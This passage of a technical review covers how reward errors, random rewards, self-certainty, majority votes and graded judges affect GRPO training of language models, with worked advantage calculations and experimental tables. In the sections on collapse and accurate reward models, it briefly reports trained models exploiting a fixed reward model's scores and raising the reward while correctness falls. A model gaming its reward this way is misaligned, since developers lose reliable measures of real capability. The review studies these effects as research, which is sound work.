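Other evidence suggests that errors can lower the final level. Gupta and Joshi point out that the prediction assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty, the equations of Rad and colleagues predict that the model settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so longer training alone would not close the gap. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) used such a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and Gupta and Joshi report that independent random errors lowered its models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Some of that loss may have come from leaving out the usual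 clipping rule, since restoring it in a short test raised the score under random errors by about 6 points.

The studies also differ on which errors are worse. In the workshop experiment, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, false positives lowered the score more. With J = 0.3, the score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

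Their theory may explain this. In a large group, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ depends on how many answers pass. The table gives this difference for a model that is usually wrong and one that is usually right.

| Share of answers that are right | No errors | 30% of right answers rejected | 30% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |
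| 90% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |

J is 0.7 in all four cases with errors, but false positives weaken the signal more when most answers are wrong, and false negatives weaken it more when most are right. The programming model was usually wrong even after clean training. If the models in the workshop experiment were usually right, the two results would agree. In that case, which kind of error is more harmful would also change as the model improves during training.

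### Correcting for known errors

If random errors helped, removing their effect should make a model generalize worse. Researchers can remove it on average if they know the error rates. An answer's expected reward is FPR if it is wrong and FPR + J if it is right, so this adjusted reward has the correct average:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

where r̃ is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6, so a pass counts as 1.33 and a fail as −0.33. A right answer passes 80% of the time and averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time and averages 0.

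In GRPO, applying this correction directly to the rewards would have no effect, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any change that shifts or scales all the rewards together. Researchers therefore apply the correction after this normalization. It also becomes unreliable as J approaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies the remaining noise.

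*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated the error rates of real reward models and corrected for them, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. Gupta and Joshi describe another method that needs only the rate of false rejections, which it estimates by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small judge. With real checkers, this method scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the uncorrected reward.

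These gains are some evidence against a regularizing benefit, but real reward models also make systematic errors, so the corrections may have helped for other reasons. The corrections also do not work on every kind of error. Zhu and Kang gave one correction the true share of wrong answer keys, but not which keys were wrong, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO.

### What a proper test would measure

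To test whether random errors regularize training, researchers would first need a run without added errors that overfits, since otherwise a regularizer has little to improve. They could train on a small, fixed set of problems until the score on new problems falls while the score on the training problems keeps rising.

Researchers could train a model with an exact checker, then repeat the training with several rates of random error added. They would use an error-free checker to score every model on both the training problems and new ones, and compare models with equal scores on the training problems. If the errors only slow learning, a model trained with them should match an earlier point in the error-free run on both sets of problems. If the errors regularize, it should score higher on the new problems.

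Clean runs with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would show whether ordinary methods give the same benefit as random errors. The errors should affect single rollouts as well as whole groups, and some runs should keep each error fixed while others redraw it. Researchers would also need to choose checkpoints on one set of problems and report scores on another. Detecting a benefit of one point would take more than the four to six runs per setting used in the MBPP experiment, where the intervals were about 4 to 5 points wide at error rates of 10–20%.

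## Random and label-free rewards that raised scores

Rewards that are reversed half the time contain no information about which answers are right, and Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing from them in the experiment by Lv and colleagues. But other researchers have raised mathematics scores with random rewards, or with rewards that a model calculates from its own output. People often cite these results as evidence that a reward's accuracy hardly matters.

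### Random, wrong-answer and format-only rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different pass/fail rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. The table shows the gains after 300 training steps.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
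| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a majority answer that was marked as wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format only | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

If most of the rewarded answers were right, most of the penalized ones were right too, because the reward was random. So the accuracy of the rewarded answers can't by itself explain why the random reward raised scores.

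The wrong-answer result is weaker than it looks, because Zhu and Kang found right answers marked as wrong in the data behind it. When they used random whole numbers as the answer key, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. A random key rewards almost only wrong answers, whereas a coin toss favours neither right nor wrong ones.

The gains also depended on the model. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with the random, wrong-answer and format-only rewards.

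### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior that training could have strengthened. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the original model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. Much of the gain therefore required no new knowledge.

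Random rewards don't favour code, so something else in training must. Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, the rule that limits how much one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. Developers often make several updates from each batch, and the limit is typically 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, a positive advantage can't raise it further, but a negative one can still lower it. Once it has fallen by 20%, the reverse is true.

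With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average within these limits. Beyond them, only the push back towards the old probability remains. An example from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, shows why this favours tokens that were already likely:

| Old probability | Pushed up if it falls below | Pushed down if it rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
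| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 (impossible) |

The second token's probability can never reach its upper limit, so clipping sometimes pushes it up and never down. Over many updates, the model could become more certain of whatever it already tended to write.

To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, or made only one update per batch so that clipping never applied. The reliable gain disappeared, although some runs still improved by chance.

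Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got a different result with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping, and some got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. A correction that small could still matter, because random updates largely cancel over many steps while a small bias in one direction adds up. The improvement without clipping is better evidence that clipping isn't necessary.

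### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and answered 2% correctly.

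They then generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in Qwen's original training data, and trained the model on 700 of them. Correct rewards steadily improved its results on 300 others, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step calculations that mostly vanished on ten-step ones.

This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen, but weaker evidence that memory explains the whole gain. Long calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new to Qwen, and the habit of writing code may not help with them. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling the published answers.

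Their results on AIME competition problems fit the memory explanation better. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after Qwen's training data ended, all rewards except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular network layers, which it links to memorized answers. However, it assumes that any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked, which is the point in dispute.

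### Model strength and stage of training

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. These rewards improved a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no similar gain. When they trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, the same Llama version and the larger QwQ-32B improved, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress. The Llama result does not rule out memorization, because they report signs that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 had seen MATH-500.

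Their theory also leaves the gain unexplained. For a group of G rollouts of which n are right, they calculate how much reward, measured relative to the group's average, the right answers lose on average when a coin toss replaces the checker:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so it is smaller for the stronger model. But this loss equals the full amount a perfect checker would have given the right answers, so the coin toss removes the whole signal in both cases. The theory can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

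In October 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues reported in *Probe with Participation Trophies* gains from random rewards that neither leaked problems nor the quality of the rollouts can fully explain. They used versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its original training, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. For the version saved at the end of the first stage, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. For a version trained on 5 billion more tokens, from data with more task-focused material, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

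The researchers also trained both versions on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier version gained 2.9. The difference must come from the model being trained, since everything else was the same.

In another test, researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model had no problems to learn from, so training probably changed how it responds to such an instruction.

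These gains are unreliable. The average gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of eight runs, and it was the largest among 12 versions from the second stage. The worst version lost an average of 11.8 points. A developer would also need correct answers to identify the successful runs.

The debate remains open in late 2026. A February revision of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as the explanation, while Mao and colleagues argue that neither clipping nor leaked problems is enough. Gupta and Joshi list the mechanism as unresolved. The explanations can overlap, since a habit or a memorized answer could supply the ability that random updates bring out. None of these explanations supports the view that accuracy hardly matters, and Shao and colleagues now say that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

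### Rewarding confidence

Other label-free rewards do contain information, because they come from the model's own predictions. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model for being confident. Their measure, self-certainty, compares the model's prediction for each token with a uniform one, in which every possible token is equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

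T is the number of tokens in the answer, p_t is the model's prediction at token t, U is the uniform prediction, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score rises as the model's predictions move away from uniform, whether or not the answer is right. With only four possible tokens, a model that gives them equal probability scores 0, one that gives one token 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.43, and one that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each scores 2.08.

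The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and two code tests. In LiveCodeBench the model writes programs, and in CRUXEval-O it predicts what a given program will output.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
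| Answer key | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer in the group | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty gave mathematics scores 2 to 3 points lower than exact checking did, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two methods match. They also conclude that self-certainty generalizes better to code, where its advantage is large for a model that trained on no programming problems.

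The lack of an answer key can't explain why self-certainty transferred better, because the vote also used no key and transferred no better than the key did. Unlike both, self-certainty scores every token, not just the final answer, and gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Some of the gain may also come from tidier writing. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced repetitive text and scored zero on LiveCodeBench. It reached 5.6% after training with the answer key and 9.9% after training with self-certainty.

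### Collapse in longer training

Majority-vote rewards can work well at first, even when the majority is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose 16 rollouts are all wrong, and the most common answer, 15, appears three times. The vote wrongly rewards those three but gives the other 13 no reward, as it should, so 81% of the rewards are correct. But the only answer it reinforces is wrong, and as the model gives that answer more often, more of the rewards become wrong.

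Gupta and Joshi report that training with such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a small set that this model may have partly memorized. In one study, every such reward eventually led to collapse on full-sized training sets, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

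Self-certainty rewards have similar problems. When a fixed copy of the model supplied the score, the trained model learned to exploit it by about step 100. Scores from the model being trained held up for 150 steps, but longer runs in other studies collapsed. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to sustain the gains by ranking the certainty scores within each answer and comparing them across rollouts.

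Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that small datasets prevent it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to a direction of change that different problems share. If updates on many problems push the model the same way, they reinforce each other, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made the collapse return.

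Fixing the labels before training avoids part of this feedback, because the majority can't shift as the model changes. Shao and colleagues did this in their majority-vote run. An outside check also helps. Gupta and Joshi reward the majority answer only if it passes a proof check in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with correct answers.

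### What this implies for regularization

None of these experiments shows that random errors regularize training. A purely random reward contains no information about correctness for the model to overfit. Shao and colleagues measured gains against an untrained model, and the random reward raised scores by 7.7 points less than the correct reward did. Chen and colleagues describe clipping as a form of regularization because it limits how far the model moves, but it does so whether or not the rewards contain errors.

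Self-certainty's advantage in code is more relevant to why exact checks sometimes generalize worse, but self-certainty systematically rewards confident answers, including wrong ones.

The random-reward results matter more as a warning about experiments that compare rewards. If a model can gain 21 points from random rewards, a similar gain from a judge or a checker is not evidence that the model learned anything from the verdicts. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend random and format-only baselines, more than one model family, and tests newer than the model. The table lists these along with other controls based on the experiments.

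| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The untrained model with several prompts | Gains that need no training |
| Random and format-only rewards under the same settings | Gains that don't depend on correct verdicts |
| A second model family | Effects of one family's habits |
| New or generated test problems | Gains from memorized problems |
| Several runs per reward | Gains due to luck |
| Longer training, with a separate check of correctness | Later collapse that the reward hides |

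The first control is to test the untrained model with different prompts, which takes little compute and can change the conclusion. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

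## Judges that teach better because their scores are finer

Like self-certainty, many judges give graded scores, so they can rank answers that a checker treats alike.

Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong. An exact checker scores each of them 0, so the group produces no update. A judge that scores the same answers from 0.1 to 0.6 does produce an update:

| Judge's score | Number of answers | Advantage |
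|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | +1.90 |
| 0.4 | 2 | +0.63 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.63 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −1.26 |

This update helps only if the judge ranks the answers correctly. If the top answer uses the correct method and makes a mistake only in the last line, reinforcing it moves the model closer to a solution. But if the judge preferred it for its confident tone, the update teaches the model to sound confident. Because GRPO rescales each group's scores, a judge that scores at random produces updates as large as one that ranks the answers correctly.

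### Ratings instead of verdicts

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether finer scores from a judge train a better model. They used GRPO to train two small Qwen models on medical and science questions that each came with a rubric. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10, and the reward combined the results using each criterion's weight. A stronger model graded the trained models' answers.

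The researchers measured ties by the share of answer pairs in a group with identical rewards and by the share of groups in which every reward is the same. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs tie, but the group still produces an update.

Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. With the more capable judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings gave the better score in seven of eight comparisons, with an average gain of 1.1 points out of 100. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, they did so in only three of eight, with an average gain of 0.4 points. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

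The gain doesn't seem to come from more accurate judgments. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed less closely with three stronger models' ratings than its true-or-false verdicts did with their verdicts, although the two formats need different measures of agreement.

However, fewer ties did not always produce a better model. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts without explanation, 69.4% of pairs tied during Qwen3-1.7B's medical training, and 38.8% of groups had no differences. When it wrote an explanation before each verdict, the figures were 34.8% and 6.2%. The two trained models scored within 0.2 points of each other on both medical tests. A tied group wastes its rollouts, but the model may still learn enough from the remaining groups.

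### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Researchers had already noticed that a more accurate reward model does not always train a better language model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that uses learned reward models. They trained T5 models, an early family of small language models, to write long answers to factual questions. They used reward models trained for different lengths of time, so the reward models' accuracy varied, for example from 49% to 69% at judging relevance. Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best language models.

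Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, which would make this an early case of a judge's errors helping training. But the evidence is weak, because the reward models that graded the final answers were only 70–78% accurate and all the experiments used one dataset. Differences in how much the scores varied could also explain the result, but only for two of the three tasks. The reward model that trained the best language model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

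Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher if its scores barely vary. Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, so it does not depend on how far apart the scores are. The speed of training does. The time t needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

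$$t \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_y\, r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is computed over the scores r of the starting model's answers y to a prompt x, then averaged over prompts. C depends on the model, the size of the increase and the penalty for drifting. Squeezing all the scores into a tenth of their range cuts the variance to a hundredth and multiplies the minimum time by about 4.6.

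The researchers also compared extreme cases, using a simplified model that can adjust the probability of each answer separately. Training it with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, as long as it scores a single good answer far above all the others.

A pass/fail checker has the same weakness on hard problems. If a share p of the answers pass, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half pass but about 0.001 when one in 1,000 does. In the second case, over 99% of groups of eight contain no right answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which corrects for uniformly compressed scores but can't distinguish between answers that all have the same score.

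To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with an algorithm that does not make this division. They treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward and compared them with several substitutes. The table shows four of the rewards.

| Reward used in training | Variance of scores | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the starting model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
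| Learned from a public collection of answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Training on a learned reward even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself during the first couple of passes through the prompts. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward, and it could fall as the model exploited the reward model's mistakes.

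After one pass, score variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, but they suggest that a reward model needs both variance and accuracy to teach well.

### A judge that gives everything full marks

A judge can use a fine scale and still give nearly every answer the same score. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, proved that a judge's score then adds nothing to their reward. In their method, one model writes the reasoning, and a second model, which does not change during training, turns it into a program. The reward for the reasoning is

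$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,u$$

V is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and s is the judge's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. The last factor, u, is the uplift, or how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate above its rate without reasoning.

Suppose the judge gives every rollout in a group the same score c. Let qᵢ be the success rate with reasoning i and q₀ the rate without reasoning. The average reward is then

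$$\mathbb{E}[R_i] = \tfrac{1}{2}q_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(q_i - q_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

The last term and the factor ½(1 + c) are the same for every rollout, so both cancel in the advantage. The advantage therefore ranks the rollouts by success rate alone, just as the tests would.

This nearly happened when the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score reasoning against a rubric, and it gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples. They also trained a judge on sets of solutions to the same problem, in which one solution was sound and the others had planted errors. The table shows the trained 7-billion-parameter model's average on four programming tests.

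| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 52.28 |
| Tests, uplift and the prompted judge | 51.55 |
| Tests and the trained judge, without uplift | 51.55 |
| Tests, uplift and the trained judge | 54.89 |

Two of these results count against the idea that any finer score will help. The reward with the prompted judge still had more than two possible values, because the researchers estimated the uplift from three attempts with the reasoning and three without it, but it did no better than the tests alone. Adding the trained judge's score to the test result did no better either. That judge's scores helped only in combination with the uplift, which measured whether the reasoning was useful.

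### A judge trained alongside the model

The best evidence for finer scores comes from a judge that learns during training. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, call their method Reinforced Adversarial Learning. It needs a set of good reference answers but no checker. Each step runs as follows:

1. The model being trained, called the generator, writes reasoning and an answer for each task.
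2. The judge sees the task and the answer, without the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set.
3. GRPO trains the generator with this probability as the reward.
4. The judge trains on a mixture of reference answers and the generator's new answers, labelled by source.

The judge's training pauses if the judge becomes too good at telling the two sources apart, because the generator would then learn little from its scores.

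The researchers tested the method on three tasks with an exact checker, which they hid from the generator and the judge. In the first, the generator multiplies two four-digit numbers. The second is Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game with an editable test. In the third, the generator reads a text description of a molecule's structure and writes its chemical formula. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly.

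| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Judge the same size as the generator | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Largest judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |

On Countdown-Code, generators trained with the smaller judges levelled off or got worse. A 14-billion-parameter judge brought its generator close to the score from exact checking, and a 32-billion-parameter judge's generator passed that score after 4,000 steps. But the lead was only 2 points, each score had an uncertainty of more than 2 points, and the judge's run was longer than the checker's. On multiplication, the larger judges also needed extra steps to catch up. On both tasks, training with a large enough judge matched the checker's final held-out performance but did not speed up learning.

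On formulas, the generator learned faster and reached a higher final score with the 32-billion-parameter judge. Its starting accuracy was lower on this task than on the others, so more groups probably had no right answer. Bou and colleagues report that many more groups produced an update with the judge than with the checker, as expected if the judge helps by breaking ties.

However, another run makes the size of this gain doubtful. Its reward was the checker's verdict multiplied by the smallest judge's score, so every wrong answer still earned 0. All the right answers to a question are the same formula, so the judge should score them almost identically, and GRPO would cancel the shared score. This reward should therefore have had nearly the same effect as the checker alone, yet the generator reached 77.6%, almost 10 points higher. If two nearly equivalent rewards can produce such different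 results, some of the largest judge's 14-point lead may be due to chance. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers also beat every reinforcement learning run on this task.

### Useful scores from a judge that is nearly guessing

On multiplication, the judge's accuracy at telling reference answers from generated ones fell towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. But answers closer to the true product still tended to score higher, and this correlation was stronger for larger judges.

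We should expect low accuracy when the generator is good, because a correct product looks the same whether it came from the reference set or the generator. If 95% of the generator's answers are right, even a judge that knows every product can identify only the wrong 5% as generated. With equal numbers of reference and generated answers, its accuracy would be at most 52.5%.

Such a judge would also give every wrong product a score of 0, since no wrong product appears in the reference set. It would amount to an exact checker, with the same ties. The real judge gives finer scores because it can't multiply perfectly and rates a near miss as more plausible than a wild guess. Its imperfection helps in this sense, but the useful errors depend systematically on how close the answer is, so they don't support the idea that random errors regularize training.

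Continuing to train the judge also seems to matter. Bou and colleagues asked a generator for research abstracts without specifying a field, although all the reference abstracts were biomedical. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed pass/fail judge, 125 of 128 final abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, even though the researchers had told Haiku in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical. With a judge that they kept training, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics remained varied. This judge also gave graded scores, so the comparison does not separate the effect of continued training from that of graded scores.

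### Partial credit from an exact checker

If judges help only by giving finer scores, a program that awards partial credit should help as much. For code, the obvious choice is the share of unit tests passed. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this share produced far fewer tied groups than a pass-or-fail score, but the model trained with it scored lower on competition problems than the one trained with pass or fail.

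They attribute this to the large number of easy tests. Before training, more than 80% of Qwen3-8B's programs passed each easy test, and on 53% of the problems in one collection, over 90% of the tests were easy. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one:

| Program | Easy tests passed | Hard test | Share of tests passed | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | Fail | 0.90 | 1.00 |
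| B | 7 of 9 | Pass | 0.80 | 1.78 |

Program A passes a larger share of the tests, although only B has made progress on the hard part. Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty. In this example, each easy test counts for 1/9 and the hard test for 1, which puts B ahead. VeRPO also gives harder tests extra weight and adds a reward for passing the whole suite. It did better than both pass/fail rewards and learned reward models, with gains of up to 8.83 points in Pass@1.

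On these programming problems, an exact checker with well-chosen partial credit was therefore better than a judge. The benefit of partial credit, like that of a judge's scores, depended on ranking the programs in a useful order.

Partial credit requires checks that report more than a final verdict. *T1* (2026), a method for training agents to work in a command-line terminal, uses 15,000 tasks whose checks report each condition separately. Another *T1* task set reports only pass or fail, so it can't support partial credit. In *Soft-SVeRL*, an answer that meets two of three requirements scores 2/3, which keeps the learning signal but also rewards incomplete work.

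The tasks in Bou and colleagues' experiment could be used to test directly whether the judge contributed anything besides finer scores. A program can measure how far a product is from the right one, or how many atoms are wrong in a formula. The researchers calculated both distances, but only to analyse the results. For the test, a generator would be trained on these distances instead of the judge's scores. The reward would have to give near misses less than full credit, since the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiment stopped improving when the checker accepted any sum within 10% of the right one.

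## Rewards that combine a checker with a judge

Checkers and judges tend to fail in different ways, so many developers use both. The designs differ mainly in how much the judge's score can change the checker's verdict.

### Ranking answers within the checker's verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe a method called HERO. The checker decides whether an answer earns about 0 or about 1, and a reward model then makes small adjustments. Each step runs as follows:

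1. Sample eight answers to a mathematics problem.
2. Use an answer matcher to pass or fail each one.
3. Score every answer with the reward model.
4. Rescale the reward model's scores separately among the answers that passed and among those that failed.
5. Train with GRPO on the rescaled scores.

Let s be the reward model's score for an answer, and let s_min and s_max be the lowest and highest scores among answers with the same verdict. The reward is

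$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the answer fails} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta z & \text{if it passes} \end{cases} \qquad z = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The settings α and β control the size of the adjustment. With both at 0.05, five answers might score as follows:

| Checker's verdict | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 6 | 1.05 |
| Pass | 2 | 0.95 |
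| Fail | 5 | 0.05 |
| Fail | 3 | 0 |
| Fail | 1 | −0.05 |

The reward model scores the best failing answer above the second passing one, but the combined reward still ranks the passing answer higher. The combined reward that Shum and colleagues used for code also ranks passing answers above failing ones.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that were easy to check, 2,000 that were hard to check, or a mixture of 1,000 from each. Each cell of the table gives the average score on four tests with easily checked answers, then the average on two hard-to-check tests, which GPT-4o graded. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

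| Training problems | Checker alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

(The paper gives the reward model identical scores on all four easily checked tests after hard-to-check and mixed training, so one set may be a copying error.)

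HERO also had the highest averages with a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. However, training problems were classed as hard to check if a generated solution had failed the checker. Some of those solutions were probably wrong, so this set may include problems that are hard to solve as well as problems with awkward notation.

Most of the benefit came from ranking the failing answers. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check tests, the score was 62.2 with no ranking, 65.2 when the reward model ranked only passing answers, 68.4 when it ranked only failing ones, and 73.2 when it ranked both. Ranking failing answers breaks ties when all eight answers fail, but it also gives a little credit to correct answers that the checker rejected, so finer scores may not explain the whole gain.

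Averaging the two scores was at best slightly better than using the checker alone. Tao and colleagues tried three weightings, which gave 55.9 to 58.7 on the easily checked tests and 60.2 to 61.4 on HardVerify-Math. The checker alone gave 58.3 and 61.0.

The narrow range for failing answers doesn't limit the reward model's influence when all eight answers fail and training divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does. The advantages are then the same however small α is, so the reward model determines the whole update. When the researchers trained with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 75% and then fell below 20%.

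HERO also multiplies a group's rewards by a larger number when the reward model's scores vary more. The researchers report that this raised the HardVerify-Math score from 69.4 to 73.2. But dividing the group's rewards by their standard deviation would cancel this multiplier, so the gain is hard to explain unless training omitted the division.

### Reviewing only the rejections

HERO never turns a rejection into a pass. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small judge to overturn some of a checker's rejections. The researchers first examined 226,000 answers that a popular answer matcher had rejected. Two larger language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. In one case, the reference answer was "any odd number of participants" and the model being graded had written "odd".

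TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned on cases like these. The reward works in this order:

1. The matcher compares the answer with the key.
2. If the matcher accepts the answer, the reward is 1 and TinyV does not run.
3. If the matcher rejects it, TinyV reads the question, the key and the answer. The reward is 1 if it judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

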